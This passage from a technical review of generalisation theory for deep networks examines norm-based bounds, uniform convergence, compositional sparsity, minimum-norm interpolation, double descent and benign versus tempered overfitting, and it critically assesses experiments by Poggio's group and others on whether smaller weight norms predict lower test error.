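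A better proof that used only the product norm would not help much. Golowich and colleagues show that networks with product norm ρ can have a complexity of order ρ/√N, so the dependence on ρ is generally unavoidable. Without a depth factor, the first term would still be about 10. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the bound by using each layer's spectral norm as well as its Frobenius norm.

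Low rank also makes little difference here. If every layer is close to rank 1, its Frobenius and spectral norms are nearly equal. A second bound by Golowich and colleagues uses this by replacing the depth factor with one that depends on the ratio between the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and the product of their spectral norms. But this bound shrinks only like N^(−1/4). With six layers and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it would improve on the first bound only if the Frobenius product exceeded the spectral product by less than about 6%.

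### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer written as a full matrix contains one copy of its filter for each input patch, so with d patches the matrix's Frobenius norm is √d times the filter's. With 225 patches, the factor is 15. The dense bound multiplies these factors across all the layers.

Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, avoid this by peeling one unit at a time. Each unit receives input from only a few units below it, so its contribution depends on the norm of its own filter and the complexity of those few inputs. If each unit has k inputs, each layer multiplies the bound by √k, but the argument ends at a single pixel instead of the whole image.

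These two effects cancel, for example, when L layers form a binary tree over 2^L equally bright pixels, with each unit combining two neighbours. The factors multiply to √(2^L), and the norm of a single pixel is smaller than that of the whole picture by the same factor. The bound is then of order ρ√L/√N, where ρ is computed from the filters. This is smaller than the dense bound by a factor of 2^(L(L−1)/4), which is about 180 for six layers and six million for ten.

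The proof uses only the largest filter norm in each layer, so it would still hold if different patches had different filters. The improvement comes from the small number of inputs per unit and does not require shared weights. This may partly explain why convolutional networks did so much better than fully connected ones in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

Galanti and colleagues tested the idea on two classes of CIFAR-5m, a set of six million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They trained with the square loss, weight normalisation and weight decay, and averaged the results over five runs. The five-layer network had about 247,000 weights and the six-layer one about 650,000, so both were overparameterised throughout.

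| Layers | Training pictures N | ρ | ρ/√N | Test error | Generalisation gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 99.5 | 4.45 | 18.8% | 18.2 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 68.0 | 0.68 | 4.8% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 182,394 | 65.0 | 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 500 | 277.8 | 12.4 | 21.0% | 21.0 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 298.4 | 2.98 | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 182,394 | 259.4 | 0.61 | 1.9% | 0.2 |

The paper describes ρ/√N as a relatively tight estimate of the gap. For the five-layer network trained on 10,000 pictures, however, ρ/√N is 0.68, about 50 times the gap. The estimate also leaves out the constants in the theorem. With five layers and nine inputs per unit, the factor for depth is at least 6.4, which raises the estimate to more than 4, and overlap between neighbouring patches raises it further. The theorem also assumes that the network fits the training data perfectly, but this network misclassified 3.5%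 of its training pictures.

Xu and colleagues are more cautious in their 2023 paper on the square loss, where they call their bounds for a network with 3.5 million weights vacuous, though "only" by an order of magnitude. These bounds are still much tighter than bounds that count weights. When Galanti and colleagues added channels in further tests on MNIST, ρ/√N stayed largely unchanged, although the number of weights grew with the square of the number of channels.

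### Comparing two networks

An upper bound on test error cannot establish premise 4, even if it is tight enough to be informative. If two networks have bounds of 0.3 and 0.4, their test errors could still be 0.2 and 0.1, so the network with the higher bound would have the lower error. Ranking them would also require a *lower* bound on the error of the network with the larger norm.

The problem is worse for the dense bound. With 10,000 examples, interpolants with ρ = 500 and ρ = 1,000 have bounds of about 39 and 78, which allow any test error. Xu and colleagues accept that a smaller ρ does not guarantee a smaller error, and they restrict the comparison to solutions of the same network trained on the same data. The table above compares different architectures, and at 10,000 pictures the six-layer network has more than four times the ρ/√N of the five-layer one but a lower test error. The section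 "Does the norm predict test error? The measurements" covers experiments on whether smaller norms go with lower test errors in practice.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norm-based bounds can also increase as test error falls. They trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, updating the weights after every example. They stopped each run once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a margin of at least 10. Since this margin is the same in every run, a larger norm means a smaller normalised margin.

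As the number of training examples, N, increased, test error fell in proportion to N^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as N^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to N. As a result, two published bounds that use these quantities grew as N^0.68. With 16 times as many examples, test error falls to about 30% of its previous value, while the bounds rise more than sixfold.

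Nagarajan and Kolter did not plot Golowich and colleagues' bound but expected it to behave similarly. They also reported that the bounds behave better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a 2021 thesis that returns to these results, considers whether the network's margins are skewed only around the training data, but finds no strong evidence that they are.

The norms in the CIFAR-5m experiments did not grow in this way. The five-layer network's ρ fell from 99 to 65 as the training set grew, so ρ/√N shrank along with the gap. But Galanti and colleagues controlled the norm with weight decay and normalisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter explicitly exclude training with weight decay from their conclusions. The CIFAR-5m results therefore support explicit norm control, but the objection to implicit norm minimisation still stands.

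### An example that no uniform bound can explain

Finding a better norm may not fix the problem, because Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear problem on which no choice of norm would help. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal has length 2/√N and points in opposite directions for the two classes. The noise has D random entries, with D much larger than N, and a squared length of about 32. Training starts with the weights at zero and adds each example to them once, multiplied by its label.

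Suppose D is 1,000 times N. The classifier's output, multiplied by the correct label, is then roughly:

- 36 on a training example, of which 4 comes from the signal and 32 from the example's own noise
- 4 on a new example, give or take 1, because its noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights
- −28 on a training example with its noise reversed, because the 32 now counts against the correct answer.

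The classifier therefore fits the training set and is almost always right on new examples. It is also very close to the maximum-margin classifier, because the training examples are nearly interchangeable. But its norm is about 6√N, so the usual bound on the test error of a linear classifier stays at about 1.9 however many examples there are. The conclusion of premise 3 holds here, but the norm bound gives no information about the test error, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

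The difficulty comes from uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds. Such a bound must hold for every classifier in the class, on all but a small fraction δ of possible training sets. Reversing the noise in a training set produces another, equally likely set. Discarding a fraction δ of the sets cannot break up all of these pairs, so both sets in some pair remain, and the class contains the classifier trained on one of them. That classifier gets every example in the other set wrong, although its test error is close to zero. The bound must be at least as large as the gap between these two errors, so it is close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, which is as far as knowledge of implicit bias could narrow it.

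Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to separate two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations near the training data. The fluctuations barely affect test error, but uniform bounds must account for them.

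The linear example is artificial, since the signal gets weaker as the training set grows. The proof also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from expected error in either direction. Explaining a low test error requires only a one-sided bound, which rules out a training error far below expected error. But Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing methods give two-sided bounds, and that making them one-sided is not straightforward.

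### Bounds for interpolants only, and bounds that use the data

The argument depends on a classifier that gets a whole data set wrong, so it does not apply to bounds that only have to hold for predictors that fit the data set perfectly. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) develops this idea for a noisy linear regression problem. It proves that ordinary norm-based bounds cannot show any learning there. A bound restricted to low-norm interpolants does show that the error of the minimum-norm interpolant tends to the best possible value as the amount of data grows.

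*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the method to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. It also shows that *all* interpolants of sufficiently low norm predict well, which helps the MIT argument because training need not reach the exact minimum norm. These are the best theoretical results for premise 4 in this group, but they concern linear regression and give no such guarantee for deep networks. The next section, "When minimum-norm interpolants predict well and when they fail", covers the conditions on the data.

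A bound can also depend on the particular data. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, compare each test example with the nearest training example after applying the first layer's weights to both. If the two are close and have similar labels, the error must be small. When there are no more training examples than values in each input, they construct an interpolant whose bound does not depend on the network's depth or width. On MNIST, they report that the bound is within 22% of the true test error on average.

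This bound is much closer to the true error than the norm-based ones, but it uses the inputs and labels of the test set, so one cannot calculate it before seeing them. It bounds the squared error, not the share of wrong answers. For MNIST, whose pictures have 784 pixels, the construction also covers at most 784 training examples.

### Targets built from small parts

Even a tight norm bound would be of little use if fitting the labels required a large norm. Poggio's group therefore combines norm control with a claim about the target, the function that training is meant to learn. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, including Poggio, argue in *Position* (2025) that deep networks succeed because practical targets are *compositionally sparse*. Such a function may have many inputs, but it can be built from parts that each take only a few, and the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial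 in the function's number of inputs. For example, g₁(g₂(x₁, x₂), g₃(x₃, x₄)) has four inputs, but no part has more than two.

A deep network with the same structure as the target function can approximate each part separately, so it needs on the order of dε^(−2) weights to approximate a function of d inputs to within ε. A network with one hidden layer can need on the order of ε^(−d). For eight inputs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 800 weights for the deep network and 100 million for the shallow one.

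Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, by translating the computation into a circuit of small logic gates. The property is so common that it is weak as an explanation. Even a table that stores random labels for 50,000 pictures has it, because the table can be written as a very large circuit of small gates. To explain why natural labels are easier to learn than random ones, the theory has to specify how many parts the target function has and how smooth they are.

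In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, including Poggio (2026), examine the link between the target function's structure and the network's norm. They study the network with the lowest squared error on the training data among all those with product norm at most K. A larger K reduces the approximation error, which falls like K^(−γ), where γ depends on the parts that make up the target, but it also increases the complexity of the class, which grows like K/√N for N training examples. Balancing the two gives the best K and a rate at which the expected error approaches its minimum. The result holds for any width above a threshold, so the network can have far more weights than training examples.

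The rates depend mainly on the number of inputs to each part. Take a target with 1,024 inputs that combines them in pairs, in a tree with ten levels, and suppose that each part's output changes at most in proportion to its inputs. The following table gives the rates in the number of examples N, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Target and method | Excess error falls like | Data needed to halve it |
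|---|---|---|
| No structure, best possible method | N^(−1/513) | 10¹⁵⁴ times as much |
| Tree, limit on the norm | N^(−1/62) | 5 × 10¹⁸ times as much |
| Tree, limit on the number of weights | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |

Structure therefore helps greatly, but the norm-based error bound still shrinks far too slowly to explain how real networks learn. The older analyses in the last row give much better rates, but they require fewer weights than examples, so they do not apply to overparameterised networks. The slow rate may be a limitation of the proof rather than of the networks. Huang and colleagues write of their approximation and estimation arguments that "Neither part is known to be sharp", and they have no matching lower bounds.

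Huang and colleagues' theorem also assumes an explicit limit on the norm and a network that is the best possible within that limit. Ordinary training neither sets such a limit nor finds that network. They describe implicit bias as an idealised search for the interpolant with the smallest product norm, but say that how this relates to their explicit constraint remains "largely open".

Finding the network can also be very hard. Danhofer and colleagues cite a result from cryptography that, if one-way functions exist (easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. A compositionally sparse target can therefore be easy to represent but practically impossible to learn. Some narrower classes are learnable, such as "staircase" functions, in which simple terms lead step by step to more complex ones. Beneventano and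 colleagues found in 2024 that SGD can identify which inputs matter in the first layer. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question whether SGD can also discover the target's parts in deeper layers, or whether this requires explicit sparsity constraints or a suitable architecture.

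## When minimum-norm interpolants predict well and when they fail

In linear regression, the minimum-norm interpolant has an exact formula, so its test error can be calculated instead of only bounded. Gradient descent from zero also finds this interpolant, so the only open question is premise 4, that a smaller norm means a lower test error. Depending on the data, noise in the labels can be almost harmless to the interpolant's predictions or ruin them.

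### Stability and the minimum norm

Poggio's group tried to connect small norm to small test error through stability, which measures how much a prediction changes when one training example is missing. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, define leave-one-out stability as the average of

V(f₋ᵢ, zᵢ) − V(f, zᵢ).

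Here V is the squared error on example zᵢ, f is the predictor trained on all n examples, and f₋ᵢ is the predictor trained on all but zᵢ. They prove that this average is at least the expected excess error of f₋ᵢ, where excess error means error above the lowest error the model allows.

For an interpolant the second term is zero, because f fits zᵢ exactly. The first term is the error on an unseen example, so its average is the expected test error with n − 1 training examples. Poggio (2020) makes essentially this observation in *Stable Foundations for Learning*. The most stable interpolation method is therefore, by definition, the one with the lowest expected test error. Stability can't explain why that error is low without a bound on the stability itself.

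The bound by Rangamani and colleagues works as follows. Let u be the difference between an interpolant and the minimum-norm one, and u₋ᵢ the same difference when example i is missing. Removing the example then changes the weights by at most

‖X†‖ ‖y‖ + 2‖u − u₋ᵢ‖ + ‖u₋ᵢ‖,

where ‖X†‖ is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of the data matrix X. This is smallest when both vectors are zero, which is the minimum-norm choice. There is a similar bound for kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities K(x, xᵢ) between a new input and the training inputs. It grows with the condition number of the matrix of similarities, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. But the kernel proof assumes that this matrix is invertible, and then there is only one interpolant of the form it considers. The comparison between interpolants therefore rests on the linear case.

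Rangamani and colleagues conclude that among all interpolants "the minimum norm solution has the best test error". This does not follow, because the bound adds a positive amount for any departure from the minimum norm, even one that improves the predictions.

Their own simulation contains a counterexample. It has 1,000 input dimensions, 200 training examples and no label noise, so the true weights w* interpolate the training data and have zero test error. The minimum-norm interpolant recovers only the part of w* that lies in the span of the 200 examples, which on average has a fifth of the squared length of w*. Its test error is therefore about 80% of the error from always predicting zero. Test error rose in the simulation as the weights moved away from the minimum norm, as expected for random directions, but moving towards w* would have reduced it to zero. The bound is also very loose, at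 about 700 times the variance of the targets for typical values in this simulation.

A weaker claim holds if there is no noise and w* is equally likely to point in any direction. The minimum-norm interpolant then has the lowest test error *on average*, because nothing in the data favours moving away from it in any particular direction. Premise 4 therefore depends on an assumption about which targets are likely.

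For deep networks, Poggio only conjectures that minimum-norm solutions are the most stable, and writes "I do not know how to prove this in full generality." In the supporting sketch, each of K layers has norm ρ. A small change Δρ in every layer changes the product of the norms by about Kρ^(K−1)Δρ, so the change is smaller when ρ is smaller. This is again an upper bound, and it treats Δρ as the same for every solution. Poggio also asks whether solutions with the same minimum norm would have the same expected error. In general they cannot, since the two minimum-norm ReLU networks that fitted the same four points earlier predicted 0.5 and 0 at the same new input.

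### Double descent

As a model gains parameters, its test error often rises to a peak where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, became widely known in 2019. According to *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), a 1989 paper may have been the first to show it for minimum-norm linear regression.

The peak comes from noise. Suppose the labels are y = Xw* + ε. The minimum-norm solution then contains the term X†ε, which splits the noise along the singular directions of X and divides each part by its singular value. A singular value of 0.01 multiplies the noise in its direction by 100. Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019), in *Double descent in the condition number*, point out that a random matrix with n rows and d columns is worst conditioned when d = n. If n and d are large and not too close, its condition number is about

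(√d + √n) / |√d − √n|.

When the number of dimensions equals the number of examples, some combination of the examples is usually very short, and fitting the noise along it takes large weights. With many more dimensions than examples, the examples are nearly perpendicular, so fitting the noise no longer takes large weights.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the error exactly for large n and d. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance σ², w* has length r and γ = d/n, the excess test error is

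σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

The table applies their formulas to 200 examples with r² = 4 and σ² = 1. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 4.

| Parameters | Condition number | Squared norm of weights | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 180 | 38 | 13.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
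| 220 | 42 | 13.6 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 400 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 3.45 |
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 0.51 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.7 |

From 400 parameters to 2,000, the norm and the condition number both fall while the test error rises, because the minimum-norm solution shrinks the signal along with the noise. The model with the lowest error in the table does not interpolate. These rows show that small weights alone cannot explain why a large model succeeds. They do not refute premise 4, because they compare different models.

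Hastie and colleagues show that ridge regression with the right penalty always has a lower error than interpolation in this setting. With 220 parameters, it cuts the excess error from 10.4 to about 1.7. Poggio concedes in a footnote that noise makes regularisation necessary near d = n.

Changing only the data can reverse this conclusion. Hastie and colleagues also consider inputs that are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that determine the target. Each additional input then gives more information about those variables. For natural choices of the settings, test error falls steadily as the overparameterised model grows, and the best ridge penalty tends to zero in very large models, so the minimum-norm interpolant is the right choice in this setting.

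The condition number does not fully predict the height of the peak. *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021) reports that test error and condition number peaked in the same region for models with up to 500 random features and 100 examples. But *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) found that models with a higher condition number at the peak had a weaker peak in test error. Their training loss was also higher, which suggests that gradient descent had not finished fitting the noise. Gradient descent converges along each singular direction at a rate proportional to the square of the singular value, so at a condition number of 42, the slowest direction takes about 1,800 times as many steps as the fastest.

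### When noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which data allow a minimum-norm interpolant to fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. The theorem uses two effective ranks, which count the directions after the k-th in different ways:

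r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If all the remaining variances are equal, both are simply the number of remaining directions. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds

σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the expected test error. This holds if k* is below a certain fraction of n. Otherwise noise adds at least a constant multiple of σ². The bounds match from above and below, so for this part of the error they settle when overfitting is harmless. Learning the signal requires in addition that r₀ be small compared with n.

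In other words, there must be a few strong directions that carry the signal and a very large number of weak ones in which the interpolant can store the noise. Suppose there are 100 training examples with Gaussian inputs, and the target depends only on one direction of variance 1. The effect of the other directions is approximately as follows:

| Other directions | r₀/n | r₁/n | Test error from noise | Share of signal lost |
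|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, each of variance 0.001 | 0.11 | 100 | 0.02σ² | 1% |
| 150, each of variance 0.067 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 2σ² | 0.3% |
| 10,000, each of variance 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 0.01σ² | 83% |

With 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001, the weak part of each example has a squared length of about 10 and is nearly perpendicular to the weak parts of all the others. The interpolant can use this part to fit the example's noise, which barely affects new predictions because a new input has almost no overlap with it. The weak directions also act like a ridge penalty of 10 added to a sum over 100 examples, which shrinks the weight in the strong direction by only 9%. With 150 weak directions, the weak parts overlap and the fitted noise affects new predictions. With 10,000 directions of variance 0.1, the implied penalty is 1,000, which removes most of the signal.

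Having infinitely many parameters does not guarantee enough room for the noise. If there are infinitely many directions and each variance is a third of the one before, r_k is 1.5 for every k, so no k* exists. For a fixed infinite sequence of variances, Bartlett and colleagues find that overfitting is harmless only within a narrow range of decay rates. For example, it is harmless when the variances are proportional to 1/(k ln²(k + 1)), but not when they are proportional to 1/k^1.1. Overfitting is harmless for a much wider variety of spectra if the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples.

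Bartlett and colleagues call extending this result to deep networks "an important open problem". Even when a very wide network behaves like a linear model, the inputs to that linear model violate the theorem's assumption of independent components.

The exact distribution of the data can matter too. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can lead to very different results, even for the well-studied interpolant that minimises the sum of absolute weights. The paper also finds conditions for harmless overfitting under a range of other norms, which is relevant to optimisers that do not favour the Euclidean norm. A month later, *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) still described the precise behaviour under such norms as an open question.

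### Laplace kernels and tempered overfitting

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that minimum-norm interpolation can fail however much data one collects. They studied the Laplace kernel e^(−c‖x−x′‖), which places a peak of width about 1/c on each training point, and added noise of +1 or −1 to a smooth target in a fixed, odd number of dimensions. With probability close to 1, the test error stays above a positive constant as the number of training points grows, even if one chooses c after seeing the data.

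The proof must treat wide and narrow peaks separately. Neighbouring training points are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. If the peaks are at least that wide, the interpolant is smooth on the scale of this spacing, so its error of exactly 1 at each training point extends to a region around that point. Together these regions cover a fixed share of the space. If the peaks are much narrower, the interpolant drops towards zero between the training points and misses the target there.

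Test error can stay above the optimum without being large. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three outcomes as the training set grows. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the best possible value, tempered if it settles at a higher value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, reaches the level of random guessing.

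For kernel regression without a penalty, they found that the outcome depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α) with α > 1, the excess error tends to (α − 1)σ², where σ² is the noise variance, so the overfitting is tempered. For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, α = 1 + 1/d, so the excess error equals the noise variance in one dimension and a tenth of it in ten. The same exponent applies to the kernels that describe extremely wide ReLU networks whose features hardly change in training. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues shrink much faster, and its overfitting is catastrophic.

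These formulas come from an approximation that treats the kernel's features as Gaussian. In one dimension, the approximation gives the right type of overfitting for a Laplace kernel of fixed width but overestimates the amount. Interpolation with this kernel approaches straight-line interpolation between neighbouring points, whose excess error is exactly two thirds of the noise variance, while the formulas give the full noise variance.

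Mallinar and colleagues also saw tempered overfitting in real networks. They trained a large convolutional network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. As the training set grew, test error on correctly labelled pictures levelled off above zero. In such experiments, it rose by about one percentage point for each percentage point of flipped labels. On pictures of the digits 0 and 1, stopping training early brought test error close to zero despite the noise, but training until the networks interpolated did not.

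A network can fit nearly clean labels exactly and still predict well because there is little noise to fit, which partly explains the original puzzle. Implicit norm minimisation is a limited explanation, because fitting noisy labels exactly harms prediction even when the interpolant has the smallest possible norm.

### ReLU networks with one input

Kernel and linear models do not learn features, so they may be poor guides to deep learning. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) therefore studies ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer of unlimited width, and the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. The norm includes the biases, and the networks also have a linear term that is not penalised. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the labels are noisy.

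These networks can overshoot the data, whereas straight-line interpolation would be tempered. Straight lines through the four points (0, 0), (0.1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1.2, 0) rise with slope 10, stay flat at 1 and fall with slope −10, so the slope changes by 20 in total. A function that keeps rising to a single corner at x = 0.6 and then falls has the same total change. Including the biases in the norm breaks the tie in favour of the single corner, so the minimum-norm network reaches a height of 6, although every label is 0 or 1.

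Spikes like this appear in any gap between training points that has a close pair of points with different labels on each side. They become taller as the pairs get closer, and a larger training set contains more very close pairs. Joshi and colleagues prove that the average absolute error nevertheless stays within a constant factor of the best possible, with high probability, while the average squared error goes to infinity. The same network's overfitting is therefore tempered under absolute error and catastrophic under squared error. A rough calculation suggests that the squared error grows only like log n, so the divergence would be hard to see in an experiment.

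If the inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid, there are no close pairs and overfitting is tempered for both measures. Classification is also less fragile, because the height of a spike does not matter if its sign is correct. Joshi and colleagues point out that balancing training error against the norm, instead of fitting every example, recovers the true function in the limit under mild conditions. The failure therefore comes from requiring a small norm and exact interpolation together.

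High input dimension can make overfitting benign in nonlinear networks too, but the known guarantees require very high dimension. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes a 2023 result for two-layer networks that learn a constant label from n training examples, some with flipped labels. Overfitting is benign if the number of input dimensions is at least of order n² log n, but only tempered in one dimension. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for 50,000 training examples would require about 27 billion input dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

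### A prerequisite, not a full explanation

Premise 4 therefore needs conditions on how noisy the labels are, how the variance of the inputs is spread, and whether the target lies in the strong directions. The MIT group partly accepts this. In their 2020 paper on complexity control, Poggio and colleagues call implicit regularisation "an important prerequisite for a full explanation", as they say it is for kernel machines. That claim is more defensible than premise 4, but in the same paragraph they go further and suggest that minimum norm, through stability, "would explain why deep networks trained with exponential losses predict well".

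An interpolant can predict well without having a small norm. In the noise-free simulation by Rangamani and colleagues, the interpolant with zero test error has about five times the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant. Training needs a preference that suits the data, and a preference for small norms is one candidate.

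## Does the norm predict test error? The measurements

Premise 4 implies that among networks that fit the same training data, those with smaller norms make fewer errors on new data. Theory does not settle whether this is true for real images, so several groups have measured it. In 2018 the MIT group found this relation when it pretrained networks on shuffled labels and when it varied the scale of the initial weights. In a 2023 experiment that varied only the initial scale, the relation did not hold. In studies of thousands of networks, the size of the weights was a poor predictor of test error. The best support comes from small arithmetic tasks, on which some networks rise from chance to near-perfect test accuracy as weight decay shrinks their weights.

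### The linear relation of 2018

In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda, Poggio and colleagues (2018) asked why two networks with the same architecture and training loss can differ in test error. To enlarge the small differences between ordinary runs, they pretrained some networks on CIFAR-10 with a share of the labels shuffled, then trained them on the correct labels. They started other networks from larger random weights. All these networks reached zero training error, but test error rose with the share of shuffled labels and with the size of the initial weights.

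They then divided each layer's weights by their Frobenius norm and recomputed the cross-entropy loss. This changes the loss but not the predicted classes. Before normalisation, the training and test losses of a five-layer network showed no apparent relation. After normalisation, the losses of a three-layer network with about 154,000 weights lay almost exactly on the line

test loss = 0.836 × training loss + 0.377,

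which explained 99.98% of the variance in test loss (R² = 0.9998).

Liao and colleagues concluded that classical generalisation bounds are tight for deep networks once one measures the loss correctly. They added that this contradicts the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper, "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization". Yet normalised training and test losses were also nearly equal for networks trained on random labels, which have zero training error and chance-level test error. Both losses were close to ln 10 ≈ 2.303, the loss from giving all ten classes the same probability. A network can therefore have a tiny gap in normalised loss and a 90-point gap between training and test error.

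### Why a line appears

The losses are so similar because the normalised outputs are tiny. On MNIST, the output for the most likely class averaged 60.6 before normalisation and 0.027 after it. For a picture with outputs f₁, …, f₁₀ and correct class y, the cross-entropy loss is ln(Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)) − f_y. Expanding this around zero gives

loss ≈ ln 10 − (f_y − f̄),

where f̄ is the mean of the ten outputs. The next term is half the variance of the outputs, which is below about 0.001 for outputs of this size.

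Call f_y − f̄ the lead of the correct class. If a network's average lead on test pictures is s times its average lead on training pictures, then

test loss ≈ s × training loss + (1 − s) ln 10.

Networks with the same s therefore lie on a line through the point (ln 10, ln 10), and the slope of the line fixes its intercept. This is an inference from the expansion, not a claim by Liao and colleagues, but their published fits agree with it:

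| Networks in the fit | Slope | Published intercept | (1 − slope) × ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on shuffled labels | 0.836 | 0.377 | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10, no pretraining | 0.8117 | 0.4333 | 0.4336 |
| CIFAR-10, true labels or random labels | 0.9642 | 0.0844 | 0.0824 |
| MNIST, different initial scales | 1.0075 | −0.0174 | −0.0173 |

The small intercept of 0.0844, which Liao and colleagues cite as evidence that the bound is tight, mostly follows from a slope close to 1. The fit's R² of 0.9999 is unsurprising for a line through two tight clusters of points.

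Much of the linearity also comes from the normalisation, which divides a network's outputs by ρ and so shrinks the training lead and the test lead by the same factor. If ρ varies more between networks than s does, the points spread out along a line whatever the test errors are. The measurements do show that the test lead kept pace with the training lead across networks with different pretraining, but these are average leads, not error rates.

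If the random-label networks have an average test lead of zero, the fits imply that their average training lead was about 0.002, against about 0.015 for networks trained on true labels. The gap between training and test loss is then about 0.002 with random labels and 0.0025 with true ones. By this measure, the random-label networks generalise slightly better, even though they memorised noise.

### The product norm in the MIT experiments

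In another plot, Liao and colleagues test premise 4 more directly by comparing three-layer networks stopped at nearly the same training loss, 0.0044. Test error rose with the product norm ρ, but the networks differed in how many shuffled labels they had seen in pretraining. Wrong labels can both damage what a network learns and increase its norm, as could the noise in the 2018 perturbation experiment, so the larger norm may not have caused the higher test error.

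The five-layer networks with different initial scales do not have this problem, because they were trained only on the correct labels. Test error rose with the initial scale, and test loss rose with ρ. This is better evidence for premise 4, although the initial scale could affect both ρ and the test results without one causing the other.

In 2023, Xu and colleagues ran two tests on their two-class CIFAR-10 network, trained with the square loss. In the first, they trained it with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% random labels, and both ρ and test error rose with the percentage. This supports the claim that fitting noise takes larger weights, which premise 5 depends on. It is weak evidence for premise 4, because we would expect wrong training labels to raise test error even if the norm had no effect.

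The second test kept the data fixed and changed only the scale of the initial weights, with ten runs at each scale. This is the comparison that matters for the theory, since the bound that Poggio and Liao derived in 2021 ranks solutions only for the same network and the same data. Xu and colleagues compared 1/ρ, which equals the margin when the network fits the labels exactly, with mean test accuracy:

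| Training | Number of initial scales | Slope of accuracy against 1/ρ | R² | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 4 | −18.968 | 0.94 | 0.031 |
| Without weight decay | 5 | −2.915 | 0.004 | 0.92 |

The theory suggests that accuracy should rise with margin. Without weight decay the two were unrelated, and with it they had a strong negative relation. The sign would match the theory if "accuracy" in the caption were a mistake for "error". But the text says that the relation between margin and accuracy "seems to break down", which fits the caption as printed.

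Four points are too few to establish a negative relation, and the effect is small. If accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1, the slope means that raising 1/ρ by 0.0005, a quarter of the largest margin in these experiments, lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues say that the significance of the effect is unclear and that it does not contradict an upper bound on the error. They are right, but this test does not support premise 4, unlike the 2018 comparison of initial scales.

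### Studies of thousands of networks

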